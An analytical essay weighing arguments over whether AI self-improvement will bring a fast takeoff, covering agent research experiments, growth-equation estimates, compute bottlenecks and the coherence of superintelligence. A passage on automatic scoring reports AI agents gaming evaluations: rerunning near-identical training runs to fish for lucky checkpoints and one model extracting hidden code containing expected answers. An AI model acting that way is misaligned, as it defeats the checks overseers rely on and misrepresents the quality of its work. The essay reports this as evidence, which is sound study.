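In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan distinguishes meanings of self-improvement that range from automated tinkering to replacing the world's AI researchers. He calls the tinkering "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automatically trying different settings, which researchers have done for years.

The automation that companies announced in 2026 was much closer to automatically testing settings than to AI designing better AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one case. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned from a huge body of text. OpenAI said that Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks. This is useful automation, but a large model that finishes a smaller one has not designed anything better than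 itself.

Narayanan's distinction is helpful, but a takeoff could begin somewhere between his two extremes, before AI had replaced the worldwide research community. A company that automated only its own researchers could run far more copies of the AI than it ever had research staff, and it could still read whatever the rest of the world published.

Even the simple kind of search has become powerful. When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs will become 52 times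 as fast.

### Tasks that a computer can check

The keynote's main argument about self-improvement is that AI does much better at tasks where a computer can check the result. Developers can let a model attempt such a task many times and reward it for each success. This is harder when nobody can define success in advance. Narayanan therefore accepts that near-term self-improvement could make AI much faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure. He argues that creativity, however, is the "epitome of an unverifiable task", because psychologists do not understand it well enough to test for it. So self-improvement might still leave AI much less creative than people.

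Narayanan offers some hypotheses to explain the difference, which he says still need testing. People seem to build their ideas from a small stock of basic concepts, a view he takes from the AI researcher François Chollet. They also improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on it can help, and he thinks today's AI cannot do this.

A sceptical reader could accept the whole argument and still worry about efficiency gains. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computing power, a company can use the computing power it saves to train a more capable model. Large gains in the part of AI research that computers can check might therefore make AI more capable in general. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they do not expect such gains to lead to explosive progress, but they give little reason in their post beyond the possibility of other bottlenecks.

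Anthropic goes further and questions how much creativity AI research needs. It counts the transformer among a few "eureka" moments, years apart, and describes most other progress as making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude now does this kind of work well. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in this account of research, but the account fits the past decade, when capability rose greatly without a successor to the transformer. If it is right, herding is also less of an obstacle.

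### Agents as researchers

Several experiments in 2026 bear on the division between what computers can and cannot check. Agents did very well when researchers gave them a problem and a score to raise. In one Anthropic project, the problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen both the problem and the score.

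In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a similar success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Here too, people already knew how to measure the faults.

Narayanan had said in his keynote that his team was running a more open-ended test, and the results came out within weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running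 Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in the agent software OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. The agent on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on.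 Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this test has weaknesses. It covered only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and several of the organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The test also allowed only six days, and few people could write a good conference paper that quickly. But the unspent money suggests that time was not the main problem, and grader bias can't easily explain such low scores. In a repeat of the table question, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding software, failed in similar ways, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

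A test by the research group Epoch AI fits Narayanan's division less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch's researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The target was the gain from a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

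The agents failed at this task even though a computer could check the result. The task lacked a series of small steps that would each raise the score a little. Speeding up training code offers many such steps, but a new training method may bring no gain until someone has the whole idea. So Narayanan's prediction held up, though for a somewhat different reason from the one he gave.

Automatic scoring can also encourage agents to cheat. Both of Epoch's agents reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models before release, had detected more cheating by Sol than by any earlier public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If people have to check every result for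 cheating, the speed at which they work will still limit the research.

### Judging research

The barrier between the two kinds of task could fall if AI could reliably judge the quality of research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could then use its judgments as the missing score. A computer could check open-ended research, and training might quickly make AI better at it. In their experiment, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

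In August, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this ability directly in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could easily move a score by five points, so 60% is weak evidence of any ability. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

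Anthropic has a more hopeful result. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. Anthropic picked the 129 moments because the researchers had made mistakes, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise over five months is more informative, if Claude can fairly judge ideas from its own models.

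### The proofs of late 2026

In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of scientific insight, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. By early December, AI had helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which was a harder test of his claim about creativity.

In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dating from 1859. The same month, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the work needed to multiply two large tables of numbers. That work grows with the size of the tables raised to the power 9/4, whereas many researchers had expected the power to be 2. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem.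 This decades-old question asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported.

The "eureka" moments in Narayanan's keynote were surprising connections between fields that seemed unrelated. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something very close to this, which he said models could not do, when it disproved a thirty-year-old assumption in statistics. The professor who had used it described the solution as an unusual combination of known methods, one that specialists had missed for decades. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* asks whether models can do anything more than recombine. All these results could be called recombination, but so could the moments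 Narayanan described.

The proofs show that highly original work can be checked line by line without a theory of creativity. Narayanan is right that computers cannot score creativity itself, but they can score what it produces in mathematics, and this has evidently been enough. His premise would have to be narrower to hold. AI may still lack the kind of creativity needed to choose a question, since people had posed all of these problems long before the proofs.

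GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on *TASTE*, which tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals experts would prefer. That same month, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to Astra. The division Narayanan drew between what AI can and cannot do still held in November 2026, but since Astra could supply the ideas for a major result, the ability it lacked looked more like judgement than creativity.

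AI research is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than the choice of good questions. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation. A company checking a training method has to use thousands of hours of processor time, and luck affects the result. Success in mathematics should therefore carry over quite well to designing algorithms but less well to large experiments.

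There was also no clean test of the newest models on a task like Epoch's. GPT-6 Astra got the best score when Epoch tried it, but its training had probably included the human method, which it partly reproduced from memory. Owen and Bye report that it still did not fully match the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea was still difficult, not only coming up with one.

### Four islands

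Narayanan claims that self-improvement need not bring humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. He illustrates this by comparing the AI community to explorers sailing to Hawaii. From far away, one name for all the islands is enough, but as the ship gets closer, the crew need to know which island they are heading for.

This corrects a confusion, since an AI system could become excellent at making its successors cheaper without becoming humanlike. Narayanan also thinks that AI can already transform the economy but that downstream barriers hold it back, and it gained this ability without full self-improvement.

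But people who expect a takeoff only need self-improvement to make very capable AI much more likely, not to guarantee it. Anthropic expects this because it thinks the skills of an automated AI researcher would transfer to the rest of science. The mathematics of late 2026 gives some support to this view, since the companies that did best at automating code also produced the proofs. It is much less clear whether such skills transfer to law or medicine. Narayanan's four goals are a good reason not to assume a takeoff as soon as a company announces self-improvement, but they are little help in estimating how likely one is to follow.

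### "Yet"

The word "yet" in the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter post describes the evidence well. They call their findings tentative and plan to repeat the test on new models. They write that if the remaining obstacles to automated research turn out to be easy to remove, "we should expect dramatic returns". Their forecast is conditional, and a takeoff is one of its possible outcomes.

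The authors think there may be other bottlenecks that nobody has recognised yet, as energy for data centres once was. That is reasonable, and it should make anyone less confident in a predicted date for a fast takeoff. But companies then spent enormous sums to relieve the energy bottleneck, so the example is better evidence of delay than of a permanent limit.

Recent limits on what AI can do have not lasted long. GPT-5.5 worked on the statistics problem for about 20 hours with several agents and failed, and its successor solved it in 90 minutes. The agents that failed at open-ended research in the summer of 2026 ran on models the companies had replaced by autumn. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted when it came out. An automated intern still needs someone to choose the problem, but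 a company with thousands of good ones has automated a large part of its research.

To support the claim that there will be no fast takeoff, Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence that models remain unable to do some essential part of research even as they improve. The *TASTE* results come closest, because the newer models did no better than the older ones. But those results cover only three models and 92 pairs, and Anthropic's test of research decisions suggests the opposite.

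An ability that AI acquires late could even make a takeoff faster. Suppose AI had already taken over nine tenths of research and lacked only judgement. On the figures in the table above, research would then be about nine times as fast, and a model with good judgement would raise that to a hundred times. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that agents are good engineers with poor judgement is a strong reason to think that a takeoff had not begun by late 2026, but a takeoff could still be fast once that judgement improved.

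## What growth models say about a takeoff, and who bears the burden of proof

If AI acquired the judgement it lacked in 2026, research would speed up a great deal. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the acceleration might or might not sustain itself. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects. An argument about takeoff can use this equation without assuming either answer, because it gives an explosion or a gradual slowdown depending on numbers that an undecided reader can try to measure.

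### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R stand for research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × R^a × A^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced a version of this equation for technology in general.

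If AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(a−b). Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter if a/b is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

If a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 6 / (1 − 0.933) months, so A becomes infinite after about 90 months. If b is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, and A never becomes infinite.

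| Improvement in software | Time if b = 0.5 | Time if b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 45 months | 100 months |
| About a millionfold | 67 months | 383 months |
| About a billionfold | 78 months | 1,184 months |

Whether a/b is above or below 1 determines whether progress accelerates or slows, but not whether a takeoff is fast. In the accelerating case, the first thousandfold improvement still takes almost four years. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the slowing case would reach that point in 17 months. Showing that self-improvement will eventually fizzle out therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

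Nobody expects software to become infinitely good. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains one way the equation overstates growth. Developers improve AI through repeated cycles of designing, training and testing a new system, and each cycle takes time. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of the cycles shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In the example with b = 0.5, a doubling would have to take about three days by month 88.

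A minimum cycle time is a good argument against a literal singularity but a weak one against a fast takeoff. If each doubling needs a training run of at least two months, the acceleration stops after about five years, but software keeps improving a thousandfold every 20 months. Ord finds a path like this plausible, with progress speeding up, settling at a faster but steady rate and finally levelling off. He adds that even if AI only made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

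### Estimates on both sides of one

We can estimate a/b from past progress. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty, and a/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms gives growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so the estimate of a/b is 1.07.

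Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates of the same ratio for different kinds of software.

| Software | Central estimate of a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the ratio between 1 and 4 and argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

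The result depends heavily on which figure is used. If b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last with the chess figure, while growth becomes unbounded in under two years with the language-model figure.

The data behind these ratios are poor. In one source that Tadepalli uses, the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. In another, improvements that work at any scale account for only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. That share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since it only reflects how widely the published numbers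 vary.

The second condition in the simulations is that AI must both become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and keep taking over new ones. The tasks left to humans would become a bottleneck if AI only grew more efficient, and a fixed number of chips would be spread over more and more work if it only took on new tasks. Tadepalli estimates the return on new abilities at 3.45, well above the required 1.

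That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the calculation behind it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. Once a model can do eight-hour tasks, every shorter task is counted as automated. But a person may need only a few minutes to decide which of two research proposals is better, and AI systems still lacked that kind of judgement in late 2026.

### When the chips run short

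So far, research effort has risen in step with the number of AI researchers. Real AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many of them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and K computing power, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start:

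R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows. R then approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so unlimited AI labour only doubles research input. With an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 16. If the elasticity is 1 or above, R has no ceiling.

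Diminishing returns offset much of the benefit of a sixteenfold increase in research input. With a still at 0.6, b at 0.5 and a starting pace that would double A in six months, adding unlimited AI labour immediately makes progress 5.3 times as fast. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, and it falls back to its old pace after 14 months, when the software is 28 times as good. At the old pace, if people could have kept it up, the same gain would have taken 29 months. With a ceiling of 2, the burst is barely noticeable and ends within six months.

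The need for computing power is therefore the best argument in this literature for Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, though they mention the cost of computing only briefly in their April 2025 essay. Unlike slow diffusion, this constraint applies inside an AI company.

Davidson gives the fullest reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of between 2 and about 100, and a well-known estimate for American manufacturing implies about 6. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to a takeoff, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers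 was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

His strongest point is that research needs computing power only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, and the ceiling disappears.

This fails if the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest models. Better software makes those models more powerful, but the number of near-full-size experiments that fit on the chips stays the same. Davidson answers that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That is good evidence against the extreme view that nothing can replace a large experiment. It is weaker evidence against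 a moderate bottleneck, since companies hired very quickly in those years and the extra staff may have made up for the lost experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix of computing power and labour changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Counting raw computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means there is no ceiling, while counting near-full-size experiments gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

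Whitfill and Wu's dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the assumption doesn't affect their conclusions. If it changed over the years, they acknowledge that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong. The answer depends on which of the two ways of counting is used, and we can't determine from the data which is right.

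Limited computing power can prevent an explosion even if it sets no hard ceiling. At an elasticity of exactly 1, AI labour raises research input only in proportion to labour's share. A machine-written summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, puts computing power's share at about two thirds. That leaves about a third for labour, which cuts the effective a/b to about a third of its value. Even the highest estimate in the table above, Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, would fall to about 0.63, below 1.

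### Fifteen percent a point

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists avoid some of these problems by asking how much each improvement in AI has helped AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and tripling it again takes roughly three times as much research effort. The loop can sustain itself only if those seven points make research nearly three times as productive, or about 15% per point.

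From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would not quite double it. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

This is evidence for the normal-technology view of the present. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and the 9% fits their suggestion that such reliance can grow without a sudden break. But the margin is thin, because the 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that it grows tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining. Other corrections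 go the opposite way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of it is achieving less.

Cunningham and colleagues end up asking AI companies for data that only the companies have, including how much they spend on running AI for their own research. Almost no public figures exist for that spending. The researchers separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones that matter to the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, for instance if a shortage of data held back the broad ones. That would be close to what Narayanan expects of self-improvement in a laboratory.

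Ord shows that, however good the data, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we assume a particular form for the equation, because returns that are high now may fall later and low returns may rise. A measured a/b of 1.2 is some evidence for acceleration, and a rising ratio would be better evidence, but neither guarantees that the acceleration would last through a thousandfold improvement.

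### Thorstad's case for a low starting point

If measurement cannot settle the matter, the burden of proof matters a lot. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that it falls on those who predict an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours, perhaps as far above us as we are above mice. He considers this extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the specific evidence, so we should believe it only on strong evidence.

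His other reasons concern why rapid growth tends to end. Ideas get harder to find. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can delay a whole process, and physical limits can stop it. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

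The growth equation already accounts for the first of these, that ideas get harder to find, through the exponent b. An estimate of 1.2 for a/b therefore includes this difficulty, which is not a further reason to doubt the estimate. Arguments that leave the difficulty out are more doubtful, and Thorstad points out that Bostrom makes roughly this mistake in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposed that AI would double in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But companies kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold.

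The argument about intelligence is shakier, because it depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. Ord points out that these ratings are logarithmic, so the same chess programs appear to improve exponentially if we measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent. We have no agreed scale for intelligence, so we don't know which description to use.

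Thorstad's distinction between growth at one moment and growth that lasts holds up best. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous model from 1960 it reached infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

However, Thorstad argues against a more extreme takeoff than the one Narayanan and Kapoor reject. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A year or two of very fast progress might be enough to take AI well past human experts. A large improvement in software is not extraordinary in itself, either. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. A fast takeoff might need a similar improvement in a year or two. That would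 be remarkable, but much less so than an endless explosion, so the claim that it will happen needs less evidence.

### History as the default

The normal-technology view starts from the assumption that AI will probably behave like earlier general-purpose technologies until someone shows otherwise. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change society, and none of them led to a takeoff. If AI is similar, the starting probability of a takeoff is low.

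AI also belongs to other groups, which suggest different starting points. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord describes, found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. On that timescale, accelerating growth is normal and steady growth is recent. Another group is technologies that help to improve themselves. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more research than the last. This may be the closest precedent, and it favours the sceptics, but people still did most of that research.

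The choice matters because it sets the prior probability. Suppose that everything we know about AI research is five times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not. A reader who started with a 2% probability of a fast takeoff should then move to about 9%, and one who started at 20% should move to 56%. These readers disagree about what AI resembles, even though they agree about the evidence on AI. Asking the other side for extraordinary evidence cannot settle that disagreement, because what counts as extraordinary depends on the prior.

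In a passage from the April essay quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there is "no useful reference class" for it and no precise model. If the lack of a reference class makes it impossible to say that a takeoff has a 30% chance, it also makes it hard to dismiss one by pointing to history. They could reply that history is a good guide to how a technology spreads, which is a separate question from catastrophe. This is reasonable for diffusion, but AI that takes over its own research would be about as unprecedented as the catastrophes they have in mind.

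### Where to put the limit

The AI Futures Project accepts that there may be limits to how fast AI can learn or improve, but sees no reason to put them "in any particular place", especially not at the human level. It compares putting them there to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that progress will stop at a certain level just because people have got no further, but it doesn't answer the economists. In the example with b = 0.75, software gets better forever, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. A sceptic who relies on diminishing returns therefore needs an estimate of a/b, but doesn't have to say where progress stops. The argument from computing power does set a limit, but it uses the elasticity to explain where that limit lies.

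People who believe in a takeoff also need to give reasons. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, calls sustained accelerating growth a strong assumption. Growth in finite systems usually bends into an S-shape, and according to the report, nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research. Someone who forecasts a takeoff is assuming that growth will slow only after AI is well above human ability, and that assumption needs support too.

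The AI Futures Project uses the start of the COVID pandemic as its own precedent. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases, with "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. The growthers were right. The project admits it could be accused of choosing a convenient example, and mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

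The comparison with an epidemic supports the side making it less than it seems to. An epidemic also has a threshold at 1, since it grows only if each patient infects more than one person on average. In Wuhan the virus had plainly passed that threshold, and extrapolation was sensible because it started from a measurement. The corresponding measurements for AI fall on both sides of the threshold, but they are too close to it to justify the confidence of people who argue from base rates.

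### What the fast forecasts assume

Forecasts of a fast takeoff also contain untested judgements. Davidson thinks abundant AI labour could probably speed up progress more than thirtyfold before computing power became the limit. He bases this on reasoning about what so many researchers could do and on conversations with people in the field. He describes the work as a rough note and gives a 10–40% chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective computing power within a year on fixed hardware. This is a wide range for a very extreme event, and Davidson takes the opposing argument seriously.

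*AI 2027* relies heavily on research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments, and expects AI to become much better at this than any person. Tadepalli's simulations leave out this possibility, so they can't test it. The post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* says that nobody can yet measure what is probably the most important unknown in its model, and that history offers no analogue for it. It adds that the AI Futures Project's intuitions differ most on this point from those of sceptics such as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

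Both sides rely on judgement where the evidence is inconclusive, but those who reject fast takeoff need more of it. Someone who wants others to take fast takeoff seriously only has to show that it is reasonably likely, and estimates scattered around the threshold are enough for that. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look further ahead because they reject fast takeoff, and this is justified only if its probability is low. The growth models do not show that it is. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to argue that large experiments are irreplaceable, or that the return on AI research is well below 1, and defend a number.

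## The argument that superintelligence is an incoherent idea

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If they are right, a takeoff could not produce superintelligence, and nobody would need to estimate the returns to AI research. Incoherence and impossibility need separate arguments, because we can only show that something is impossible once we know what it would be. The argument for incoherence is that intelligence is not one measurable scale, and the argument for impossibility is that on many tasks people with good tools are already close to the best anyone could do.

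Superintelligence is usually defined as AI that far exceeds the best humans or organisations at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't mention a scale of intelligence and describes something that isn't obviously impossible, so at least one of the arguments has to work against this definition to show that the idea is incoherent.

### Larger than a human

A popular diagram of the intelligence explosion places species along a line of increasing intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan reject this picture because intelligence is not well defined, especially for comparing species, let alone measurable in one dimension. They also think AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. People gained their power through knowledge and tools, while their bodies and brains hardly changed.

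The AI Futures Project answered with its favourite joke, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). In the paper, dated 1 April, Garfinkel and his co-authors offer seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human, though they admit that lamp posts exceed humans in a narrow dimension. One proof is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or something more complicated. Another is that humans are already universally large, since they can stand on chairs or climb onto each other's shoulders. A third is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together.

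The April 2025 essay has a counterpart to all of this, with chess in place of the lamp post. The AI Futures Project concludes that we should ignore the difficult cases and say with confidence that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

The parody is a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of an agreed scale that no comparison makes sense. If one thing exceeds another in every dimension, we can compare them without agreeing on how to weigh the dimensions. The parody is less fair to the worry about systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others. Height, weight and volume usually rise together, but an AI system can be very strong in one ability and weak in another. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, supplied the main ideas for a major algorithm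 but did no better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred. Calling such a system smarter or dumber than a person tells us very little.

Replacing "intelligence" with "power" doesn't solve the problem of lacking a scale. A surgeon and a central banker can both change their surroundings, but nobody has a scale for comparing their power. If the lack of a scale made intelligence a useless idea, it would make power a useless idea too. Power also depends on what people allow a system to control, so switching to it changes the subject from how capable AI becomes to what happens afterwards.

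### A takeoff without the word "intelligence"

A fast takeoff is easy to describe without the disputed word "superintelligence". Suppose someone lists many cognitive tasks and records how well expert teams did each one with the tools of 2025. In a fast takeoff, the share of tasks on which AI far outperforms those teams would rise from a small fraction to nearly all within months or a few years.

People would disagree about how much each task should count. In this invented example, one person gives mathematics 60% of the weight, programming 30% and negotiation 10%, while another swaps the weights of mathematics and negotiation. The figures below are the shares of tasks on which AI beats the teams.

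| Stage | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation | Total, mostly mathematics | Total, mostly negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 60% | 10% | 73% | 33% |
| Late | 99% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 96% |

These two people's estimates of how far AI has come differ by 40 points early on and by two points later. The vagueness that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about is a real problem partway through a takeoff, but it has almost disappeared by the end.

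Small pieces of such a list already exist. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours each to solve ten problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous round. Ten problems from one field are a small sample, but the improvement is visible without a theory of intelligence.

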